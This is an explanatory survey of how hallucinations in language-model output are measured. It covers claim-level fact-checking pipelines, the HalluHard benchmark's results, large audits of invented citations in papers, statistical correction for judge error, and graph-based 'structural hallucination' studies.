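Public competitions have begun to use the level of agreement among annotators. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* recorded both the majority verdict on each output and the share of five annotators who rejected it. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the scoring in a competition the following year, which covered 14 languages. Detectors had to find the passages that more than half of the annotators had marked, and to predict how strongly the annotators had agreed about each passage that any of them had marked. A detector could therefore earn credit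 for recognising that a passage was disputed.

The organisers of the 2024 competition acknowledged that five annotators are too few to estimate the spread of opinion precisely. If 40% of all qualified readers would reject the twelve-year claim, a random panel of five would still reject it by majority about 32% of the time. Larger panels of experts would be very expensive, so it makes sense to start with a few annotators and a written rule, and pay for more opinions only on claims that remain in dispute.

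## Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and people check them slowly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked two postgraduate students to check about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, and the work took around ten hours. Evaluators therefore leave most of this checking to software, which usually works in six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
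2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Choose the claims worth checking.
4. Retrieve evidence for each one.
5. Have a judge model compare the claim with the evidence.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

In 2023 Min, Krishna and colleagues published FActScore, whose approach later methods followed. It breaks a long text into short factual statements and measures the share that a source supports. In 2024 Wei, Yang and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks each claim using Google Search. A language model writes a query, reads the short extracts in the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

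No single method has replaced these two. Fan and colleagues, who published the HalluHard benchmark in February 2026, report that most evaluations were still using SAFE at that time. Newer judges keep the six steps and mainly improve the retrieval. Some pass each claim to a model that plans its own web searches. HalluHard's judge opens the cited web pages and PDFs and stops searching when it has enough evidence or after five rounds.

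### How each step can go wrong

The Aldmoor answer has five claims if each sentence counts as one. But a checker could also split the first sentence into two claims, that the clinic opened in Leeds and that it opened in 1998. The source supports both, so under strict entailment the hallucination rate drops from four in five (80%) to four in six (67%), although the answer is the same.

Splitting can also separate a conclusion from the condition it depends on. "If Dr Osei was the first director, she ran the clinic for about twelve years" is a fair inference, but software that keeps only the second half turns it into an unconditional claim, which a strict judge will reject. Splitting can let invented causes through too. If the software splits "The clinic closed because Dr Osei left" into a closure and a departure, a judge may confirm both in a register, even if her departure had nothing to do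 with the closure.

The second step replaces words such as "it" and "she" with names. Suppose an answer describes the Aldmoor clinic and a rival, then adds, "It closed in 2012." If the software links "it" to the wrong clinic, a true statement may look false or a false one may look supported. Some statements can't be checked on their own. For example, a programming answer may define a function and use it later, and a web search for the function's name will find nothing. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem, so they judged each programming answer as a whole.

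Software that checks factual claims has to skip greetings, opinions and suggestions. If it mistakes "The clinic could open a second site" for a factual claim, it will find no source to support it and will count the suggestion as a hallucination. HalluHard extracts only statements that cite a source and attribute something to it, and it leaves out expressions of uncertainty. It therefore doesn't check invented details in sentences without a citation.

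SAFE reads only search extracts, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document. One answer cited a review article on leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, for a claim about how they could contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts described the review only in general terms. HalluHard's judge opened the article, found the discussion and accepted the claim. An ambiguous extract can also lead SAFE to accept a claim that the full page does not support.

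Opening the documents helps, but a judge can still make mistakes. HalluHard's judge found a US appeal court decision, *Chapa v. Department of Justice*, online but rejected a correct citation to it because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. The judge also reads only about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, which a program selects for relevance, so the judge may miss a qualification elsewhere in the document.

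Even with the right evidence, a judge needs a rule for how much it may infer. HalluHard instructs its judge not to infer anything the source does not state, and to treat partial support as no support. One answer cited a 2006 book by Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should guide struggling students with questions, and gave examples for a physics class, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the claim because those questions are not in the book, but the human annotators accepted it as a reasonable application of Dweck's ideas.

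The same judge was sometimes too lenient. It accepted an answer that turned a US court's decision in a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" into a general rule about puns and double meanings. The court had decided that the phonetic spelling still described the product. A human reviewer objected that the court had laid down no such rule.

The last step is to calculate a rate, which depends partly on how the benchmark counts claims that the software failed to check. HalluHard does not count a claim as a hallucination if its source page won't load, so it can miss a fabricated claim that cites a blocked page. A citation too vague to identify one source is counted as a hallucination, even if a suitable source exists.

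### HalluHard's questions and conversations

Fan and colleagues define hallucination as output that neither the model's learned knowledge nor the documents in its context support. Nobody can search the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute. Fan and colleagues instead require the model to cite its sources. If the judge can find the cited source and it contains the claim, they take this as evidence that the model drew on that source. This is a generous assumption, since a model can cite a real paper for something it learned elsewhere or guessed.

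The benchmark has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Legal cases (250).** Fan and colleagues took 200 from an earlier study of legal research tools and had a language model write 50 more from past California bar exams. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the model must say whether a court can hear testimony that he had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.
- **Research questions (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000.
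- **Medical guidelines (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
- **Coding (200).** These cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir. The judge looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

After each of the first two answers, another language model wrote a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation had three turns. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except coding and checked five random claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per field. For coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 answers.

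One argument for checking a fixed number of claims per answer is that it makes models comparable even when some write much more than others. This does stop a long answer from dominating the average, but it measures only precision, so a model can still score well by making a few safe claims.

### What the benchmark found

The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for some of the seventeen configurations. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the rate with web search.

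| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| Research | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.1 | 92.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Coding | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 31.7 | 54.7 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 | 61.9 | 75.9 |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, from about 60% to about 30%, but nearly all of the drop came from research and medicine. Its coding rate rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's legal rate. The averages also mix two units, because the coding rate is the share of answers with at least one error, while the rates in other fields are based on individual claims.

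For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the content. In each pair of figures, the first is without search and the second is with search.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Unsupported, among claims with a good reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% | about 74% → 24% |
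| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% | about 66% → 49% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates to correct for double counting. The judge's instructions generally make it mark the content as unsupported whenever the reference is wrong, so some of the fall in the middle column only reflects the fall in wrong references. Without search, 84.0% of Claude's claims failed on one or both measures, including 38.6% that had a wrong reference. The other 45.4% had a good reference that did not support them, which is about 74% of the claims with good references.

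Search nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's bad references, but about half of its claims with good references still went beyond the source. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. They also note that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between them.

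The judge tests each claim together with its citation, so a true statement fails if the cited paper doesn't contain it or if the page number is wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases, but some of those cases may be true statements with faulty citations. Claude's 84% on research questions may include such statements too.

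Error rates rose in later turns in the three fields with citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared later, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions were also meant to be specific, and specific questions may call for sources that the models know less well. In coding, error rates fell as the conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

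More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Models that reasoned for longer tended to cite more sources and make more claims, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up and guessed more often when it was real. This is probably because an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training text to prompt an answer, but too few for the model to get it right.

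The tested models date from August to December 2025, and all now have successors. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. That figure appears to come from OpenAI's own testing, so it isn't comparable with Claude's 30% on HalluHard. Only rerunning HalluHard with the same questions and judge would show how difficult it still is for newer models.

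### How well people agreed with the judge

The two postgraduate students independently extracted and judged the claims from the ten research answers. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges with the verdicts the students had settled on.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
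| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge also cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. The software extracted all 120 claims that both students had extracted, plus eight more, seven of which the researchers considered valid.

The sample is small, though. The six-percentage-point gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven claims, and claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE erred because it lacked evidence, which supports the case for reading full documents. The other half came from how strictly each judge treated wording. The two students disagreed about this too, since one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

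In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with the judge 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. The reviewer was responding to verdicts the judge had already given, and Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests this can raise agreement. The published checks cover only research and law, so they provide no direct evidence about the medical and coding rates.

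### Why citations are easier to check than other claims

Software can check whether a cited paper exists by looking up its title in large public databases, which list most of the academic literature. These databases are about as close to a complete reference as open-domain text has, so a paper whose title is missing from all of them probably doesn't exist. A lookup requires no knowledge of the subject, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that it catches errors that even experts tend to overlook.

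Even with a database to check against, an evaluator needs a matching rule to decide whether a generated item is the same as one in the database. HalluHard's rule is very strict. Its judge rejected a genuine physics article because the answer gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record listed 637–645. People made mistakes like this long before language models existed, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, notes that they make invented references harder to identify.

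### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how often references failed to match any known work before language models came into wide use, and how much that rate rose afterwards. This meant they didn't have to decide which individual references a language model had invented.

They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the researchers took a random 10% of its recent papers.

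Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that did not look academic, such as news items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any that had a clear record there or that several papers had cited.

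The share of citations still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the normal rate of typing errors and database gaps, and anything above it as invented citations.

| Archive | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
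| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends up to August continued until December, they estimate 146,932 invented citations in the four archives in 2025.

The rates are far below HalluHard's because authors discard many of the references that models invent, and also cite papers they found themselves. Experiments that asked models for references have found that between 19.9% and 91.4% were invented. The invented citations that remained in papers were spread thinly over many of them, which suggests that authors had accepted a few suggestions without checking. Fields whose papers showed more signs of machine-written text also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if language models were responsible.

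The estimate is conservative for several reasons. The method checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors or a false date passes, and it tolerates misspellings. GPT-4o-mini may have discarded an invented government report as non-academic, and an invented title passes the Google Scholar step once several papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as references in other papers. The four archives also hold only a fraction of the scientific literature.

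Other parts of the method could push the estimate the other way. The last four months of 2025 are a projection. PubMed Central supplies nearly two-thirds of the August total, although the researchers examined only a tenth of its papers. Databases may also be slow to list new work, so 2025 papers that cite other 2025 papers could have more unmatched references even when those references are real. The Google Scholar search should catch many of those, and Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. The figure of 146,932 is less exact than it looks, but the sharp rise is hard to explain without language models.

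Their method estimates how many citations are invented without identifying them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) instead identifies individual invented citations in papers from six language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Its software flagged suspicious entries among about 740,000 citations, and people checked each flagged entry by hand and found 300 papers with invented references. This count is also a lower bound, since nobody checked the citations that the software had passed.

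*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a third approach in a biomedical audit of 125.6 million references. It checked only the roughly 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number, both standard identifiers for papers. This restriction makes matching more reliable but leaves out almost a quarter of the references, including any invented ones without an identifier.

### What an existing citation leaves unproved

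Suppose the Aldmoor answer cited a real newspaper article for the claim that the clinic closed after Dr Osei left. The citation would pass an existence check even if the article described only the clinic's opening, reported plans for a closure that never took place, or wrongly reported that the clinic had closed.

Fan and colleagues report a case in which a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct. But SimpleQA's creators deliberately chose questions whose answers should not change over time, so the claim was close to the opposite of the truth.

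Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles and much harder to detect, and the HalluHard results are consistent with this view. When Claude answered research questions with search, its references were wrong 7% of the time, but about a quarter of its claims with good references went beyond the source. An evaluator who checks only whether citations exist would report a large improvement from search and miss most of the errors that remain.

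### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues' baseline is a simple way of correcting for a checker's false alarms. An evaluator can correct for missed hallucinations too, if the judge's error rates are known. Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags, and c the share of sound claims that it clears. The judge flags some claims correctly and others by mistake, so the rate it reports is

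r = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, and that the judge catches 90% of hallucinations and clears 85% of sound claims. It flags 90 hallucinations and 135 of the 900 sound claims, so it reports a hallucination rate of 22.5% when the true rate is 10%. Most of the claims it flags are sound, even though its verdict is right for 85.5% of all claims, which is close to the agreement that HalluHard's judge achieved on content.

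Solving the equation for h gives the correction:

h = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. It works only if s + c is greater than 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the judge flags sound and hallucinated claims at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about h.

The same judge would report these figures at other true rates:

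| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 75.0% |

This judge overestimates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below 60% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 60%. It never reports a rate below 15%, however good the model is. If a new model reduced the true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by less than a third. A judge that is adequate for weak models can therefore become inadequate as models improve.

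The corrected rate is very sensitive to c. With a reported rate of 22.5%, the true rate is 3.6% if the judge clears 80% of sound claims instead of 85%, and 15.6% if it clears 90%. A validation set of 120 claims with a 10% hallucination rate contains about 108 sound claims, which would give c only to within about seven percentage points either way, and twelve hallucinations, which are too few to estimate s precisely. If the estimate of c is badly off, the formula can give a negative rate.

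Fan and colleagues publish overall agreement instead of separate values for s and c, so nobody can apply the full correction to HalluHard's results. Overall agreement still limits the error, because the reported rate cannot differ from the true one by more than the share of claims the judge gets wrong. If HalluHard's judge is wrong about content 12.1% of the time, the true rate behind Claude's reported 29.5% for unsupported content could be anywhere from 17.4% to 41.6%. This range assumes that the students were right and that the judge is as accurate on Claude's answers as on the ten in the test.

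### When the judge and the model share mistakes

The correction assumes that s is fixed for a given judge, but s also depends on which errors the judge has to catch. A judge model is often trained on much the same text as the model it checks. If both models learned the misconception that Edison invented the light bulb, the judge may accept that claim, and a web search may return pages that repeat it.

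Suppose an evaluator measures s = 90% on errors from a wide range of models, then uses the judge on a model whose true hallucination rate is 10%. Half of this model's hallucinations are errors that the judge also makes, so it always accepts them. In 1,000 claims with 100 hallucinations, the judge misses those 50 and flags 90% of the other 50, which is 45. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 sound claims, which is 135. The measured rate is therefore 18%, and the formula then gives (0.18 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 4%.

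A rival model with the same true rate but no misconceptions in common with the judge would still get 22.5%, or 10% after correction. The judge would therefore report a gap of 4.5 percentage points between two equally reliable models, and the correction would widen it to 6 points.

HalluHard may have this problem, because GPT-5-mini wrote many of its questions, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. It gave itself a hallucination rate of 75.9%, so it was hardly lenient overall, but it may still have missed errors typical of OpenAI's models. Retrieved documents mean the judge doesn't have to rely only on its memory, but it still has to interpret them. Hebbar and colleagues' chess judges also had outside evidence, and Gemini still found fewer errors in its own commentary than GPT-5.4 did.

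The remedy is to measure s and c on claims from the model under test, with labels from people who have checked the sources. Labels from a third language model are not an adequate substitute if it has the same misconceptions. The sample also has to include claims that the judge cleared, because mistakes shared by the judge and the model appear only among those claims. In the example, a random sample of 200 cleared claims would contain about 13 hallucinations if the claims came from the model that shares the judge's misconceptions, and about 3 if they came from the other model.

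## Structural hallucination, or errors in how facts are connected

An answer can get most of its individual facts right and still be wrong about how they fit together. A history of a scientific field might name the right people, books and dates but present a minor figure as the founder. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced a term for such errors in March. He defines structural hallucination as a mismatch between the relations in generated material and those in a documented source, and describes three forms of it:

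- An answer makes a peripheral concept central.
- An answer distorts the bibliography of a subject by leaving out works, adding works that the source does not contain, or crediting them to the wrong people.
- An answer combines plausible claims in a way that implies a relation the source does not support.

Boudourides contrasts the term with taxonomies such as that of Huang and colleagues, which sort errors in individual statements. This slightly overstates the difference, because their taxonomy already has a category for wrong relations, with Edison and the light bulb as the example. But it has no way to score a whole pattern of relations at once.

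### A network of five people

Suppose a reference records that A worked with B, C and D, and that D also worked with E. In a model's answer, A worked with B, B worked with C and D, and D worked with E. Each version can be drawn as a graph, with people as nodes and working relationships as links.

| | Reference | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links | A–B, A–C, A–D, D–E | A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E |
| Links for A | 3 | 1 |
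| Links for B | 1 | 3 |
| Links for C | 1 | 1 |
| Links for D | 2 | 2 |
| Links for E | 1 | 1 |

A common measure of overlap between two sets X and Y is Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The two graphs share all five nodes but only two of their six distinct links, A–B and D–E, so the link overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

Centrality measures show which nodes the error affected most. The simplest measure counts each node's links, and by that count the most central node changes from A in the reference to B in the answer. Betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a node, shows the same change, with A lying between five pairs of people in the reference and B between five in the answer. Boudourides also uses PageRank, which gives a node a high score when other high-scoring nodes link to it.

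The two graphs have the same shape, since swapping the labels A and B turns one into the other. Any statistic that describes only the shape, such as the number of nodes with three links, will be the same for both graphs and so can't reveal the error.

### Does the idea reduce to false claims and omissions?

In this example, a checker that treats each link as a claim will find that B–C and B–D are not in the reference. Checking the reference's links against the answer will then show that A–C and A–D are missing. When two graphs have the same nodes, they can differ only in extra or missing links, so structural errors are not a third kind of error.

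But evaluators of open-domain text usually check only the claims in an answer. An answer that gives only A–B and D–E contains no false claims, so its hallucination rate is 0%. Yet it omits C, the person at the centre, and leaves the other four with one link each.

Measuring recall would show that half the links are missing, though not which half. The table compares three answers with the reference.

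| Links in the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Person with most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E | 50% | 50% | 50% | B |
| A–B, D–E | 100% | 50% | 67% | Nobody |
| A–C, A–D | 100% | 50% | 67% | A |

The last two answers have the same score, but a reader would learn from only one of them that A was the central figure. This is the best argument for graph measures, because they can show that some omissions and false links change the overall picture more than others, though they don't detect a new kind of falsehood.

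An answer that only omits things is harder to classify. Under the usual definition it is not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false or unsupported, but Boudourides counts omission as part of structural mismatch. Van Deemter's example of a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane raises the same question. Reiter's standard would count the short answer as an error if it led readers to believe that A was no more important than E.

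Graphs also miss some errors. An answer could state all four links correctly and then devote three paragraphs to E. Its graph would be perfect, but a reader would probably remember E as the main figure. And if the links mean "taught" instead of "worked with", an answer that swaps every teacher and pupil will score full marks unless the graph records direction.

### Three benchmarks

Boudourides tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, on three sources. In each case software gave the model enough to identify a record, such as a philosopher's name, and asked it to fill in the other fields from memory. The software then compared the results with the source, using a matching rule that he writes as

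M(u, v) = 1 if and only if A(r(u), r(v)) = 1, ρ(u) = ρ(v) and E(u, v) = 1

Here u is a generated item and v is a reference item. The first condition requires them to belong to the same record, and the second requires them to come from the same field. The third compares their text, in a way that differs between benchmarks.

The first source was the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which groups English words under 1,000 numbered "Heads" such as Greatness and Permission. Each Head lists nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, along with cross-references to other Heads. Boudourides drew 30 Heads at random from the 997 that his software could read. A generated term counted as a match only if it was identical to one in the book, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

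For Greatness, the book refers readers to Infinity, Importance, Superiority, Multitude, Completeness and Wonder. The model gave Power, Influence, Eminence and Excellence, none of which match, so it scored zero. For Permission, the book refers only to Consent, which the model included along with Law, Authority and Power. In the first version of the paper, F1 ranged from zero for adverbs to 4.4% for cross-references. When meaning was compared separately, nouns and adjectives had similarity scores of 0.43 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model had apparently produced words on the right subject that differed from those in the 1911 book.

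The second source was Wikidata, a public database, which supplied records for 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The fields were birth and death dates, birthplace, citizenship, field of work and the people who had influenced each philosopher. Two values counted as a match if one contained the other or they shared at least 60% of their words or numbers. When a value did not match, the software looked for it in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

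Boudourides illustrates the rule with the German philosopher Kuno Fischer. Wikidata gives his birth date as 23 July 1824, and the model gave 22 April 1824. The two dates share only the year, so they don't match. Boudourides notes that this mismatch alone does not make the model's date a hallucination. The rule is rather odd for dates. If the software measures the 60% over the three parts of a date, 23 July 1834 would pass despite being ten years out, because the day and month are right.

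Much of this benchmark isn't about structure. A wrong birth date, for example, is an ordinary false claim. Only the influences field describes how philosophers relate to one another, and it had the lowest F1, at 10.3%.

The third source was Dimensions, a commercial research database, from which Boudourides took 50 publications about COVID-19 and the 654 works they cite. The model returned 53 citations, and none for 36 of the 50 publications. It did fairly well on the type of publication, with an F1 of 70%, but scored only 1% on the papers' DOIs.

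### Why the figures changed

Boudourides has since revised the paper, and two of the main results look quite different.

| Measure | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of nodes with Roget's *Thesaurus* | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Hallucination rate for philosophers | Over 93% in every field | 40% to 90%, depending on the field |

The overlap with Roget tripled because the software now compares single terms instead of segments of the book's lists. If "right, right hand" is compared as one segment, a model that answers "right" gets no credit.

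The change in the second row comes from a new denominator. In the first version, 58.5% of the model's answers about citizenship matched Wikidata, yet the hallucination rate for citizenship was 97.4%. Those can't both be shares of the same answers. The old rate makes sense if it was the share of *unmatched* answers that DBpedia also failed to confirm. To get the share of all answers, one multiplies:

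hallucination rate = (1 − precision) × old rate

| Field | Precision | Old rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 58.5% | 97.4% | 40.4% |
| Death date | 26.2% | 99.1% | 73.1% |
| Birth date | 25.8% | 98.8% | 73.3% |
| Birthplace | 14.4% | 93.8% | 80.3% |
| Field of work | 18.5% | 98.6% | 80.4% |
| Influences | 9.2% | 98.7% | 89.6% |

The last column ranges from 40% to 90%, the same range as in the current version. The hallucination rate for citizenship fell from 97% to 40%, which could have happened without any improvement in the model's answers.

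The most striking evidence in the first version concerned the first form of structural hallucination, in which a peripheral concept becomes central. In the graph built from Roget, the nodes with the highest PageRank were words related to the right-hand side, such as "dextrality", "right hand" and "starboard". In the model's graph, they were "brown", "tawny", "hazel" and "chestnut". Boudourides concluded that modern colour words had displaced Roget's vocabulary, and his table listed "brown" as the replacement for "dextrality".

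The 1911 *Thesaurus* has a Head called Brown, which includes chestnut, russet, tawny and cinnamon. The random sample probably included both that Head and the one for the right-hand side. If so, the model answered two separate requests rather than replacing one set of words with the other, and different Heads happened to come top in the two graphs. This explanation is simpler, and the current version no longer treats the PageRank results as evidence that the centre moved.

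Two other findings from the first version need similar caution. Boudourides reported that 1,005 of the 1,066 nodes in the model's graph were missing from Roget's 2,708. That leaves 61 shared nodes out of 3,713, an overlap of 0.016 rather than the published 0.028. He also reported that the two graphs had almost the same modularity (0.948 for Roget and 0.944 for the model), which measures how cleanly a graph divides into clusters. He took this to mean that the model had learned the form of a thesaurus but not its content. But the prompt asked for a set of word lists for each of 30 Heads, so lists of random words would also have produced about 30 neat clusters.

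### What the three benchmarks can support

The results are fairly convincing evidence that gpt-4.1-mini can't recite these sources from memory, but much weaker evidence that it misrepresents how a subject is organised. Boudourides now limits his conclusions to the model and procedures he tested, and has dropped the first version's claim about language models in general.

Some of the low scores were partly due to the study's design. Each response about a Roget Head was limited to 1,024 tokens, which limited the length of the lists. Even if all 1,066 of the model's nodes had been in Roget's graph, the overlap would have been only 1,066/2,708, or 0.39. Exact matching lowered the score further because it gave no credit for synonyms or other forms of the same word. Boudourides did not test how the results would change under a looser matching rule.

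The first version reported a citation recall of 8.1% (53 out of 654), but 53 is the number of citations the model returned, so the true recall was lower if any of them were wrong. For most of the publications, the model returned an empty list, which is arguably the right response when it doesn't remember the references. This benchmark mostly counts omitted references, whereas Zhao and colleagues' audit counted references that did not exist. If the software counted invented citations the same way as real ones, a model could reduce its omission rate by inventing more.

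The reference is not ground truth either. Listing Wonder rather than Eminence as a cross-reference for Greatness was an editorial choice, and another thesaurus could reasonably choose differently. Who influenced a philosopher is a matter of fact, but scholars argue about it and Wikidata's lists are incomplete. The revised paper therefore describes the method as a comparison between two documented graphs and replaces "fabrications" with "source-nonmatched" terms. The new wording is more accurate, but it leaves open how many of the mismatches should be called hallucinations.

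### Using graphs to find errors in long text

Researchers can also use graphs to find false statements in a long answer without a reference graph. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, had a model write encyclopedia-style articles about 300 subjects, some famous and some obscure. The prompt asked for densely connected facts, and the articles averaged 644 tokens. Three annotators, chosen from ten by a qualification test, marked the hallucinated sentences, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.75.

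The detector starts by generating five more answers to the same prompt. It then works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the facts from all six answers, along with qualifiers such as dates and places. "Dr Osei directed the Aldmoor clinic until 2010" would become a fact about Dr Osei and the clinic, with 2010 as a qualifier.
2. The software makes each fact a node and links it to the people, places and dates in it. Two facts in different paragraphs are then connected if they mention the same person.
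3. The software pairs facts from different answers when they have the same subject, a similar relation and at least one kind of qualifier in common, and it scores how closely the rest agrees. A language model separately checks any fact that has no partner.
4. The software flags a sentence if its facts score below a threshold.

Li and colleagues measured how many steps in the graph separate each hallucinated fact from the facts that bear on it. They compared their detector with several others, including GCA, an earlier graph-based method that leaves out the qualifiers.

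| Steps to related facts | Share of hallucinations | F1, new detector | F1, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 60% | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| One or two | 28% | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| None | 12% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The advantage comes almost entirely from errors that depend on distant parts of the text, which the method connects. But the distances come from the same kind of graph as the detector uses, so the test may favour it. The network that passes information between nodes has untrained weights, yet replacing it with a simpler one cut F1 for sentences from 72.4% to 51.5%, a surprisingly large drop that is hard to explain.

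The larger limitation is that the detector compares a model's answers only with one another. It would probably have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. But if all six answers credit Edison with inventing the light bulb, the claim looks sound because the answers agree. The detector also misses any omission that all six answers share. The method is therefore useful for finding false sentences through the connections between facts, but it can't establish whether an answer has given the wrong person the central role.

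### Relations in software diagrams

Some documents make relations explicit, so an evaluator doesn't have to extract them from prose. One example is a UML class diagram, a software plan with boxes for kinds of things, such as customers and orders, and lines for how they relate. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on drawing these diagrams from written descriptions. The model did 20 exercises three times each, with different amounts of randomness, and wrote out its reasoning before the code for each diagram.

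The researchers annotated all 60 runs and sorted the errors into eleven types. One is the unsupported relation, which is close to Boudourides's third form. In the description for one exercise, a project uses requirements and produces a system. The model drew both as parts belonging to the project, with one system and any number of requirements per project. The description doesn't specify ownership or numbers, though a designer might make the same guess. Rahmanian and colleagues allow a relation only if specific words in the description justify it, which puts their rule at the strict end of the scale of support.

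Another type, the structural mismatch, shows why the arrangement of facts can matter even when the facts are familiar. In an exercise about a film shop, the model planned one class for films and another for the items in stock, which held their prices and availability. In the finished diagram, it merged the two, making availability a property of the film. The shop could no longer record that one copy of a film was on loan while another was on the shelf.

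Nearly half of the errors (48.2%) were discrepancies between the model's reasoning and its final code. Departures from the written description made up 30.9%, and flaws within the reasoning 20.9%. In a smaller test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, departures from the description were the most common kind of error.

Agreement between annotators also depended on what they were comparing. In the 40 runs that two people annotated independently, agreement (F1) was 94% for discrepancies between the reasoning and the code, 80% for departures from the description and 62% for flaws in the reasoning. Comparing two explicit lists of classes and relations is easier than deciding what a paragraph of prose allows. This suggests that annotators would agree less often on structural hallucination in ordinary essays than they did on diagrams.

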